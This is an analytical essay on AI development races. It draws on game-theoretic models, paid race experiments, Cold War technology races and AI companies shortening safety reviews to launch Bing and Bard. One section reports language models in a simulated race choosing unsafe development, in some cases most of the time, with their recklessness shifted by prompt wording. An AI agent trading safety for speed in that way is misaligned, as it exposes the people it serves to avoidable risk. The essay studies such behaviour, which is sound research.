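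Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum sum up their case in a table of payoffs for two states. On the view they oppose, a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. They lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1 to account for catastrophic risks, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 to account for doubts about dominance. With these changes, a state gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back.

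But on those numbers it doesn't lose anything either, and if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A cautious government that couldn't influence its rival would race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case against racing therefore also depends on influencing the rival. They argue that racing may persuade the opponent that racing is necessary, while holding back makes the opponent substantially less likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless.

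It also matters which side doubts the prize. A government that doubts it has less to fear from losing, but a rival that believes in it could still cause a disaster that harms both. If the prize turned out not to exist, the rival would have risked that disaster for no gain.

### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, teams often take greater risks when they know how capable their rivals are, while in Fudenberg and Koh's models secrecy makes restraint harder. These findings don't conflict. A team in the one-shot race can't respond to its rivals' choices, so it can use this knowledge only to judge how much safety to give up. In a longer race, companies can respond to what they see. Each has a reason not to speed up, because its rival would follow, and each may be able to stop without being left behind.

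Even in a one-shot race, the effect depends on what states learn about the gap between them. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states compete less when they learn they are far apart, while those that learn they are close have more reason to cut safety.

Better monitoring can also backfire in a longer race. Fudenberg and Koh consider companies that aren't sure whether their rival would ever be willing to stop. Companies that trust each other very little race until disaster, while two that trust each other a great deal, and are both willing to stop, are very unlikely to race forever. With a moderate amount of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse. A company that will soon learn of its rival's stop may wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither may stop. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first puts a company at so little disadvantage that the problem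 goes away.

Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that can see its rival is years behind has time for safety work. Near the end, though, a country that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe AI of its own. Tan suggests combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize, so that the loser has less reason to rush.

Inspectors might therefore do more good by reporting whether each company is keeping to an agreed limit than by publishing how close each one is to the most powerful AI. Rivals could still respond to a breach, but a company that was behind would be less likely to learn that it had only weeks left to catch up. None of these models includes such an arrangement, and rivals who heard about a breach would still learn that somebody had pulled ahead.

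## How people and language models behave in race experiments

The race models rest on assumptions about how developers weigh danger, rivals and prizes, which researchers can test by paying people to race. In the experiment closest to an AI race, players tended to become reckless after a rival had been reckless. Everyone in that experiment competed for the same prize, so the evidence on the effect of a bigger prize comes from contests unrelated to AI.

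### A race between two invented companies

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) built a game from the repeated race model that Han had helped develop. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each ran a fictional company and raced against one other participant, whom the software picked at random.

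In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players could expect about nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

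The winner, but not the loser, then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that had been unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk.

The table shows the average earnings per player in a nine-round race, calculated from these rules.

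| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, two reckless players earn slightly more than two careful ones. At 60% and 90%, two careful players earn much more than two reckless ones, but a player can still take the whole prize by being unsafe once if the rival never responds. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% barely reduces that temptation.

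Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and that their willingness to gamble would affect how they raced. But after the opening round, people in both groups were unsafe about 56% of the time, and the gambles they had chosen in an earlier task didn't predict their behaviour. The group with a maximum risk of 10% was unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference, because the researchers added this group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 34% of the other participants.

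The researchers then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that people tended to do what their rival had just done. If a player was roughly level with their rival and had been safe in the last round, their odds of being unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the rival had been unsafe in that round as when the rival had been safe. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance into about 65%. (The ratio is e raised to the regression coefficient, which is 0.61 or 0.64 depending on the version.)

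The link is weaker in the researchers' pre-planned regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). Copying is still the most likely explanation, since strangers matched at random had little other reason to behave alike, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

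The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people unsafe, has less support. In one version of the analysis, when both players had just been safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of being unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant (p = 0.048). A version that ignored players' opening moves gave a slightly smaller effect that was not significant (p = 0.113). In simpler versions that averaged over all situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe, perhaps because being unsafe had put them ahead. Evidence from other contests is also inconclusive. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) cites research in which leading fund managers took more risk when they faced interim reviews, while trailing managers took less.

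Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could earn more by being unsafe without running any risk. Therefore, even if trailing players were more reckless, fear of losing was not necessarily the reason.

The instructions described winning as achieving "technological supremacy", but the prize was £2 in every race. Fernández Domingos and Han therefore can't say whether a larger prize would have made people less careful. They also can't say whether competition did, because nobody played without a rival and unsafe development would have paid more each round even without a prize. Players also risked only their own earnings, and people might be more careful when they could endanger others or, as in Gan's model, less careful.

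### Contests with larger and smaller prizes

Other experimenters have varied what the winner gets. In *Honesty in tournaments*, Conrads, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2014) had pairs of people compete by rolling dice and reporting the results, which they could lie about. People were more honest when the winner's pay was close to the loser's. A smaller gap in pay makes lying less profitable. If the higher number wins and a coin toss settles ties, someone who rolls a 3 against an honest rival can raise the chance of winning from 42% to 92% by reporting a 6. That lie gains them 50p on average if the winner gets £1 more than the loser, and £5 if the winner gets £10 more.

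Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, let contestants work harder or sabotage their rivals' output. Contestants did more of both when the gap between the winner's and the losers' pay was larger. These two experiments are good evidence that people behave worse to win when they have more to gain, but weaker evidence about safety work, because lying about a die or sabotaging a rival doesn't risk a disaster. A company that skips tests also endangers itself, which may deter it.

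A single large prize doesn't always produce the most cheating. In *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, Freeman and Gelber paid people to solve mazes and found that some claimed to have solved more than they had. False claims were most common with several prizes of different sizes. A poor solver probably has little reason to lie when only the winner gets anything, but with several prizes, claiming one extra maze can move almost anyone up a place. Sharing the gains from AI may therefore reduce corner-cutting if it narrows the gap between winning and losing, as a windfall clause would, but not if it creates more prizes worth competing for.

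Winner-take-all prizes also encourage gambling. In *Grind or Gamble* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2019), contestants could invest in raising their average performance or in making it more variable. When the winner took everything, they invested substantially in variability, which makes sense because losing badly pays the same as losing narrowly. A scheme with three prize levels gave the experimenters partial control over how much contestants invested in variability.

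*Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* cites a model of winner-take-all contests in which contestants take as much risk as they can, however large the gap between winning and losing. In theory, then, the size of the prize might not matter if taking risks has no downside in itself. Taking risks does have downsides for AI developers, so a larger prize can still change their choices.

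People may also take more risk than their own interests justify. In the most competitive contest that Eriksen and Kvaloy (2015) ran, the best strategy was to take no risk, but fewer than 10% of participants chose it in the first rounds. Most of the others took even more risk as the contest went on, and the previous winner's decision strongly influenced what rivals did next. People took less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when the experimenters stopped telling them what the winner had done. If AI companies also imitate successful rivals, one company's lucky gamble could make the others less careful, even if they would have done better by ignoring it.

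### Language models in the same race

In August 2026 the two researchers behind the £2 race and a team in Vietnam published *Humans Are More Diverse*. In it, seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time, while the models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was unsafe 22% of the time and its Claude Opus 5 33%.

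Each model also behaved much more uniformly than the human players. Claude Opus 5 made the unsafe choice in essentially every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. This is the better policy at both levels of risk for two copies that always make the same choice. People's behaviour changed little between the two levels. GPT-5-nano made the unsafe choice 12% to 15% of the time, whatever the maximum risk. GPT-5.4-nano made it 54% of the time, close to the human average, but hardly reacted to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

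The wording of the prompt mattered at least as much as the choice of model. In some races, the researchers varied the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk. The share of unsafe choices was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the most risk-loving description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model.

The race models generally predict more danger with more competitors, but the language models did not become steadily more reckless as the number of companies rose from three to five. GPT-5-nano acted unsafely 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of companies.

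It isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Its share of unsafe choices ranged from 0% to about 33% depending on the story used to present the same race. Larger models might understand the game better, but most of the seven tested were small and cheap. The results are therefore weak evidence of how companies behave. They are more relevant to AI agents that make research decisions for a company, because a line in the prompt could determine how careful such an agent is.

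### Role-playing the race

In role-playing games, people can negotiate, spy and deceive one another, none of which the laboratory race allowed. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players act as the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build AI that would radically transform the world.

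The companies in the game generally ended up racing. Their players stressed safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. Theft of models or research secrets was one of the most common events. Cooperation usually happened only when governments imposed it, and even then players often deceived one another and struggled to build trust.

Races often split the players into national blocs, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that guarantees each state's autonomy, whoever builds the AI. In the race models, such a guarantee would reduce the prize for winning by making losing less bad. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, so nobody won outright.

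These players were competing for something closer to dominance than £2, but the evidence is much less rigorous. It consists of three senior facilitators' recollections in interviews with an independent expert, and they describe events as happening "often" or "generally" instead of counting them. The designers also built the game around a race, partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and there were no sessions without rivals for comparison. Players may not have behaved like the leaders they portrayed, since even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other.

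## Earlier technology races in which catastrophic risk was accepted

During the Second World War and the Cold War, American and Soviet officials hurried to build bombs, missiles and spacecraft before an enemy did, and some of them knowingly exposed people to serious risks without those people's knowledge. Historians can often establish what the officials feared, who estimated the danger and who decided to go ahead. It is harder to establish what they would have done with no rival, and without knowing that, nobody can tell whether the race led them to cut corners or they were simply careless.

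### Whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to set off fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The next year Teller, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and several other physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), tradition has it that they quickly dealt with that topic and spent the rest of the meeting on a hydrogen bomb.

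If a bomb could ignite hydrogen, it might also ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took this worry to Arthur Compton, the head of the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, as Nautilus recounts. Several physicists did the calculations and found that igniting the atmosphere was "incredibly impossible", according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

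Hot air loses energy as radiation, so a nuclear fire can spread through it only if fusion releases energy faster than radiation carries it away. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out this argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react far more readily than they probably do. Even then, at the most dangerous temperature they considered, the air lost about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained, and no bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers this a fairly definitive refutation. He notes, however, that the three men admitted a "distant probability" that the fire might spread in some more complicated way, and wanted further work on it.

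Accounts differ on how large a risk Compton would have taken. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported him as saying that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent points out that the 1946 report contains no probability, nor anything from which to calculate one. When he asked Bethe about the number in 2000, through an intermediary, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it far too large. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Bethe had earlier written that ignition was "simply impossible". Time reported that soon after the war he had told a Senate committee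 only that it seemed "extremely unlikely".

Kent still thinks Compton probably said it, because Compton never corrected Buck. If he meant it, he was willing to run a three in a million risk of killing everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so the expected loss was about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. That makes the threshold easier to understand, but the calculation leaves out everyone who would never have been born. Compton, one of the project's leaders, also chose the threshold without asking anybody outside the project.

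Compton also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. That is the opposite of "Better dead than Red", and his enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model would be well below 1. He said this fourteen years after the war, when it was easy to say. But the physicists did investigate the danger three years before the test, and there is no sign that they rushed. The check took a few people a short time, so we can't tell from it what they would have done if it had meant a year's delay.

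### Racing an enemy that had stopped

Most of the scientists who pressed for the bomb feared that Hitler would get one first. This fear was reasonable, since German scientists had been the first to split uranium. But in June 1942 Germany decided against a large bomb programme. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay about races that turned out to be mistaken, gives three reasons for the decision. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and his physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other weapons needed the materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, could not guarantee that fission wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. It is hard to know how much the third reason mattered, because the first might have been enough on its own.

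Most US spending on the bomb came after that decision, reaching 0.4% of national income in 1944. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) nevertheless concedes that the scientists were "surely right" to press for the project in 1942, given how little they knew about Germany's. That seems fair, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb justified a great deal of effort.

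That argument weakened as the evidence changed. British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1994). They made no great effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they did hear. American planners had apparently rejected Germany as the first target by May 1943, but the scientists whom Makhijani interviewed did not know this at the time. At a dinner in Los Alamos in March 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who was at the table, recalls in *Rotblat Account* his shock at hearing this while thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans.

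By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he not tell anyone why. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Colleagues who shared his doubts most often told him they were staying to see whether the calculations would come true. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he thought that most scientists at Los Alamos had no such doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

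The Manhattan Project kept up its pace after Germany surrendered in May 1945. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), President Truman needed to know whether the bomb worked before he met Stalin at Potsdam in July. Hours before the test, Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would destroy the world. Groves was annoyed at first but later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves.

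Fear of a German bomb therefore does much more to explain why the project began than why it continued. Someone who races only out of fear should stop when the rival does, as Rotblat did, but the war with Japan and the coming rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the project new reasons to hurry. *Are you really in a race?* suggests that the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, on the assumption that no American government would have spent so much on them in peacetime. That is plausible, but the Soviet Union might have spent that much.

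### Castle Bravo

The United States had a real rival in the race for the hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and five months later Truman approved faster work on a hydrogen bomb. An advisory committee under Oppenheimer saw no valid military use for such a weapon, while supporters of the bomb feared that the Soviet Union alone would have one. In November 1952 the United States tested Ivy Mike, a device that weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building. The following August the Soviet Union tested a less powerful device that a bomber could carry. According to *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), the United States responded with an emergency programme to produce a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could deliver.

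Castle Bravo, the first test under that programme, took place on 1 March 1954 at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons, but it produced 15 because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel would react. Fallout reached inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

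Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo's high yield, the result of a famous error about lithium, did not by itself cause the fallout on the islands. A later test in the same series yielded seven megatons, close to what the designers had expected of Bravo, and its cloud was nearly as large as Bravo's. Both men worked for institutions that had inherited the American testing programme, so they had some reason to defend it. But if they are right, the decision not to evacuate the islanders looks worse, because the test would have endangered them even at the expected yield.

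In 1952 the planners had been much more careful. Before Ivy Mike they removed everyone from the test atoll and moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited place, onto a ship. They held a meeting about whether the explosion could cause a tsunami and had two scientists calculate whether its dust would cool the Earth. Afterwards they measured puzzlingly little fallout. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) explains that the wind blew most of it north, and they had mapped only what fell to the south.

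Planners for the 1954 tests took the missing fallout as good news. With military budgets shrinking, they decided to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders, but also ordered that no test go ahead if it would endanger them. According to *The Bravo Accident*, the final forecast was that some winds might blow towards the nearest inhabited atolls, but that debris would take 12 to 15 hours to arrive and would by then have decayed to safe levels. General Clarkson, the task force commander, confirmed his order to fire.

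The Soviet Union was a rival in both years, so rivalry alone can't explain why the United States evacuated Ujelang in 1952 and nobody in 1954. Competition was more intense in 1954, but moving a few hundred islanders would have required money more than time. The race probably did add to the danger by leading planners to schedule several enormous explosions before they understood the fallout from the first. After Bravo succeeded, however, the scientists in charge cancelled the test of another device already assembled on site, because it might have been the largest American explosion ever and they no longer had a good enough reason to set it off.

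### The Soviet plutonium works at Mayak

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a Soviet bomb built as fast as possible and put Lavrenti Beria, his former secret police chief, in charge. The plutonium came from a secret plant in the Urals, now called Mayak, whose first reactor started in June 1948. By early 1949 the tubes that held its uranium were leaking. The safest course was to discard the damaged fuel and load fresh uranium, but there wasn't enough for a second load, so workers took out tens of thousands of pieces of highly radioactive fuel and sorted them for reuse. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the bomb project, helped with the sorting and received a large dose of radiation.

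In those years the plant also poured radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers downstream drank from. The managers knew the waste was dangerous, but nobody told the villagers what was in the water. The first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

The fuel recovery is the clearest example here of a race making people accept more danger. With another year, the managers could have waited for more uranium. The fear that ruled out waiting was reasonable, because only the United States had the bomb and it had already used it. The river is a less clear example, because the same government had disregarded its people's lives even when it was not racing a rival. In the 1930s it worked thousands of prisoners to death building the White Sea canal.

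Haste in the 1940s explains even less about the plant's worst accident. In September 1957 the cooling failed on a tank of waste, which exploded and contaminated a strip of country some 300 kilometres long. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people. By the time of the explosion, the Soviet Union had possessed the bomb for eight years, long enough to build safer tanks and fit them with working instruments. Secrecy probably mattered more than haste, because it kept outsiders from learning about the danger and objecting.

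### Missiles and bombers

In the late 1950s American experts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have a large enough lead in long-range missiles to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, and Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning missiles out "like sausages". *Are you really in a race?* recounts that by 1961 satellites and spies had shown that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the problem for years at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, later called the fear an illusion.

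The Soviet Union thus needed to catch up, and it was counting on a new missile, the R-16. On 24 October 1960 a fully fuelled R-16 developed faults on its launch pad. The safe procedure was to drain the fuel and start again, which would have taken weeks. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, ordered repairs on the spot and sat down near the rocket to watch. The rocket's second stage ignited, killing him and more than 70 others. The government said he had died in a plane crash.

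The United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union, but a few weeks' delay would hardly have changed the balance between them. Nedelin was trying to launch before the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November, and he had promised Khrushchev results. The arms race made the missile important, but the launch date and the decision to keep about 200 people around a fuelled rocket came from Nedelin and a system in which few people could refuse him.

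On the American side, fear of a surprise attack led to the airborne alert. From 1961 the Air Force kept about a dozen B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, loaded with hydrogen bombs, so that some would survive if missiles destroyed the airfields. Constant flying made crashes inevitable. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its two bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode. A weapons engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that one simple switch had prevented a catastrophe. In January 1966 a bomber collided with a tanker over Palomares in Spain. The accident scattered plutonium over farmland, and one bomb was lost in the sea for nearly three months.

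Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, then wanted to end the flights. The military objected, and they compromised on four bombers a day. In January 1968 one of the bombers crashed near the American base at Thule in Greenland with four bombs aboard, and the Air Force ended the alert at once. It could do without the flights because submarines and underground silos now held missiles that would survive an attack.

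The airborne alert is a good example of a government accepting a known danger because of a rival whose strength it had initially exaggerated. It resembles the protective side of a competition, in which a country takes risks every day to avoid being defenceless. It doesn't fit the model of a race well, because neither side could win by keeping bombers in the air.

### Two spacecraft in 1967

Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1 failed within three months of each other, while the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to land people on the Moon. On 27 January 1967, three American astronauts were rehearsing a launch in a sealed capsule filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal pressure. A fire broke out, probably from faulty wiring, and they died before anyone could open the hatch, which swung inwards. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel.

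President Kennedy had promised a Moon landing by the end of the decade, and that deadline put pressure on the whole programme. But NASA had used pure oxygen in every earlier American capsule without a disaster, and in 1965 one of its own managers had severely criticised the work of the Apollo capsule's manufacturer. These are signs of bad habits and bad management, which a deadline makes worse but does not create. After the fire, NASA flew nobody for 20 months while it redesigned the capsule, and it still reached the Moon in July 1969, so it evidently had time to take much more care earlier.

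Soyuz 1 is more plausibly a case of rivalry. In the two years since a Soviet cosmonaut had last flown, the Americans had flown ten crewed missions. All three attempts to launch the new Soyuz without a crew had gone badly wrong. Officials nevertheless put Vladimir Komarov in the next one, on 23 April 1967, and planned to send up a second crew to meet him. Faults appeared as soon as he reached orbit, and controllers brought him home early. His parachutes failed and he was killed. An engineer with no competitor would surely have flown at least one successful test first. But the leadership also wanted a spectacle for the coming holidays, and historians can't easily separate that motive from the desire to beat the Americans.

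### When governments held back

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, although the Soviet Union was still a rival, and the United States then destroyed its stocks. The country lost little by giving them up. Nixon's advisers doubted that germs had much military use, because they act slowly and can drift back over one's own troops. The United States could deter attacks with nuclear weapons instead. It also had an interest in discouraging cheap weapons of mass destruction, which would help poor countries more than rich ones.

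The renunciation did not lead the Soviet Union to stop. Both countries signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, but the Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to *Are you really in a race?*, it did so at least partly because it assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Like the United States in 1944, it was racing a rival that had already stopped. The programme did not bring it dominance, and in 1979 anthrax from one of its military plants killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk. Stopping unilaterally turned out to be safe for the United States, though mainly because the weapons were of so little use.

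The American supersonic airliner is a milder case. Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union had flown its Tu-144 at the end of 1968. Supporters of an American rival warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and possible damage to the ozone layer, and Congress ended funding in March 1971. The United States lost very little, since airlines flew only 14 Concordes. A Tu-144 crashed at the 1973 Paris air show, where the Soviet and Concorde teams were competing for attention.

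In both cases, and when the Air Force grounded its armed bombers, the government already had a substitute for what it gave up. Losing would have been an embarrassment or a small commercial setback. These decisions show that governments can hold back despite a rivalry, but they are weak evidence of what a government would do if it believed the winner would dominate everyone else. Also, no one at Los Alamos or Mayak was in the position of Congress, which had the power to stop the airliner and no part in building it.

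### What famous disasters can prove

People who write about the dangers of racing naturally look for races that ended badly, but those cases alone cannot show whether rivalry causes disasters. If five of a hundred hurried projects and five of a hundred unhurried ones ended in disaster, a history of races would contain five disasters even though hurrying had made no difference. Finding out whether rivalry was the cause would also require counting the hurried projects that went well and the disasters that happened without a race.

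People also take risks carelessly when they face no enemy. Kent's main subject is a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, which some people feared could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical speck of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists reviewing the collider's safety had strong theoretical reasons to think this couldn't happen. But their first draft also said that the evidence left "a comfortable margin of error" under assumptions that ruled out only a risk above roughly one in 10,000. They withdrew the remark after Kent objected. Their standard was looser than Compton's, even though they weren't racing for dominance. Kent concludes that experts with no stake in an experiment should help judge it, and that society should agree on an acceptable risk beforehand.

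The record also leaves out some of the worst cases. The Soviet government hid the Mayak explosion and the truth about Nedelin for about three decades, and the engineer's conclusion about Goldsboro stayed secret until 2013. No record could include a race that destroyed humanity, because nobody would be left to write it, so humanity's survival doesn't prove that governments have been careful with risks of that size.

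Some writers on AI draw a different lesson from these cases, that it is important to check whether the race exists. *Are you really in a race?* warns that people worried about AI could become convinced of an "AGI gap" and back an all-out national effort against a rival that isn't making one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests this mistake may be especially likely with AI, because software is harder to inspect than missiles and, as the AI researcher Missy Cummings has argued, a country can fake progress in it fairly easily. But governments have also underestimated their rivals. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to take about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years, with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project. The history supports spending heavily to find out what a rival is doing, rather than assuming that it is or isn't racing.

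A race to superintelligence could endanger the people running it, whereas the harm in most of these cases fell on others. Fallout from the Bravo test harmed the people of Rongelap, and waste from the bomb programme Beria ran harmed villagers who drank from the Techa. The officials responsible largely ignored these dangers because they fell on others, as the companies in Gan's model do. The danger that physicists examined earliest and most thoroughly was ignition of the atmosphere, which would have killed them and their families along with everyone else. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that leaders take more care over a disaster they expect to share, provided that they believe in it before they have to decide. Developers who think the danger from AI is small would not feel the same fear.

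## What AI companies have cut to launch sooner

The first visible cases of AI companies putting speed ahead of safety to beat a rival involved dangers far smaller than human extinction. Staff at Microsoft and Google warned in 2022 and 2023 that chatbots would spread false information and give harmful advice, and both companies released them anyway. Later cases involve tests for much worse dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Most of the evidence comes from unnamed employees who spoke to journalists, but the companies have often confirmed the basic facts while disputing how to interpret them.

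### Bing and Bard

Microsoft was in a hurry even before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In spring 2022, some of its ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report. That summer, chief executive Satya Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October, Microsoft reassigned most members of one of its largest technology ethics teams to other groups.

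Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 model to its Bing search engine in February 2023. OpenAI had told Microsoft to slow down because the model needed more training, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a delay, since the chatbot would compete with ChatGPT, but its advice turned out to be right. The chatbot was soon arguing with users, and it urged a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. Microsoft quickly limited the length of conversations and later relaxed the limit, according to Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early*.

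Microsoft may also have bypassed its own safety review. In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint board to examine powerful models before their first release, and Microsoft says GPT-4 went through this process. But in April 2026 the New Yorker reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Both accounts could be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test began.

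Natasha Crampton, who ran Microsoft's responsible AI work, answered that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, and that six years of work on ethics allowed the company to "move nimbly and thoughtfully". Microsoft said it had also limited the first release and built filters against harmful content. A few weeks after the launch, it laid off the remaining members of its ethics team, though Crampton said hundreds of other employees still worked on ethics.

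Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, wrote in a March 2023 email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry just then about things the company could fix later. He thought whichever company launched first would stay ahead for good just because it had started earlier, sometimes by only weeks. Like people who expect a decisive strategic advantage, he believed that being first would bring a lasting prize, but he was thinking of a market.

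Google is a clearer case of a company reacting to a rival, because it had held back similar technology. It announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release. After ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). Meta employees circulated memos urging their company to speed up its approvals too. Meta had released its own chatbot three months before ChatGPT, and its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the public found it boring because Meta had made it safe.

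Jen Gennai led the Google team that checked whether products followed the company's AI principles. In December 2022 she told the team it might have to compromise. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough on fairness, where the team would normally want 99%, according to Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The following March, two of her reviewers recommended blocking the launch of Google's new chatbot, Bard. One employee had found that its advice on landing a plane would often lead to a crash. Two people told the New York Times that Gennai removed the reviewers' recommendation and played down the risks.

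Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to give an opinion on whether to launch it. She said she had added risks to their list and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited release with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, about six weeks after Microsoft unveiled its chatbot. Some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

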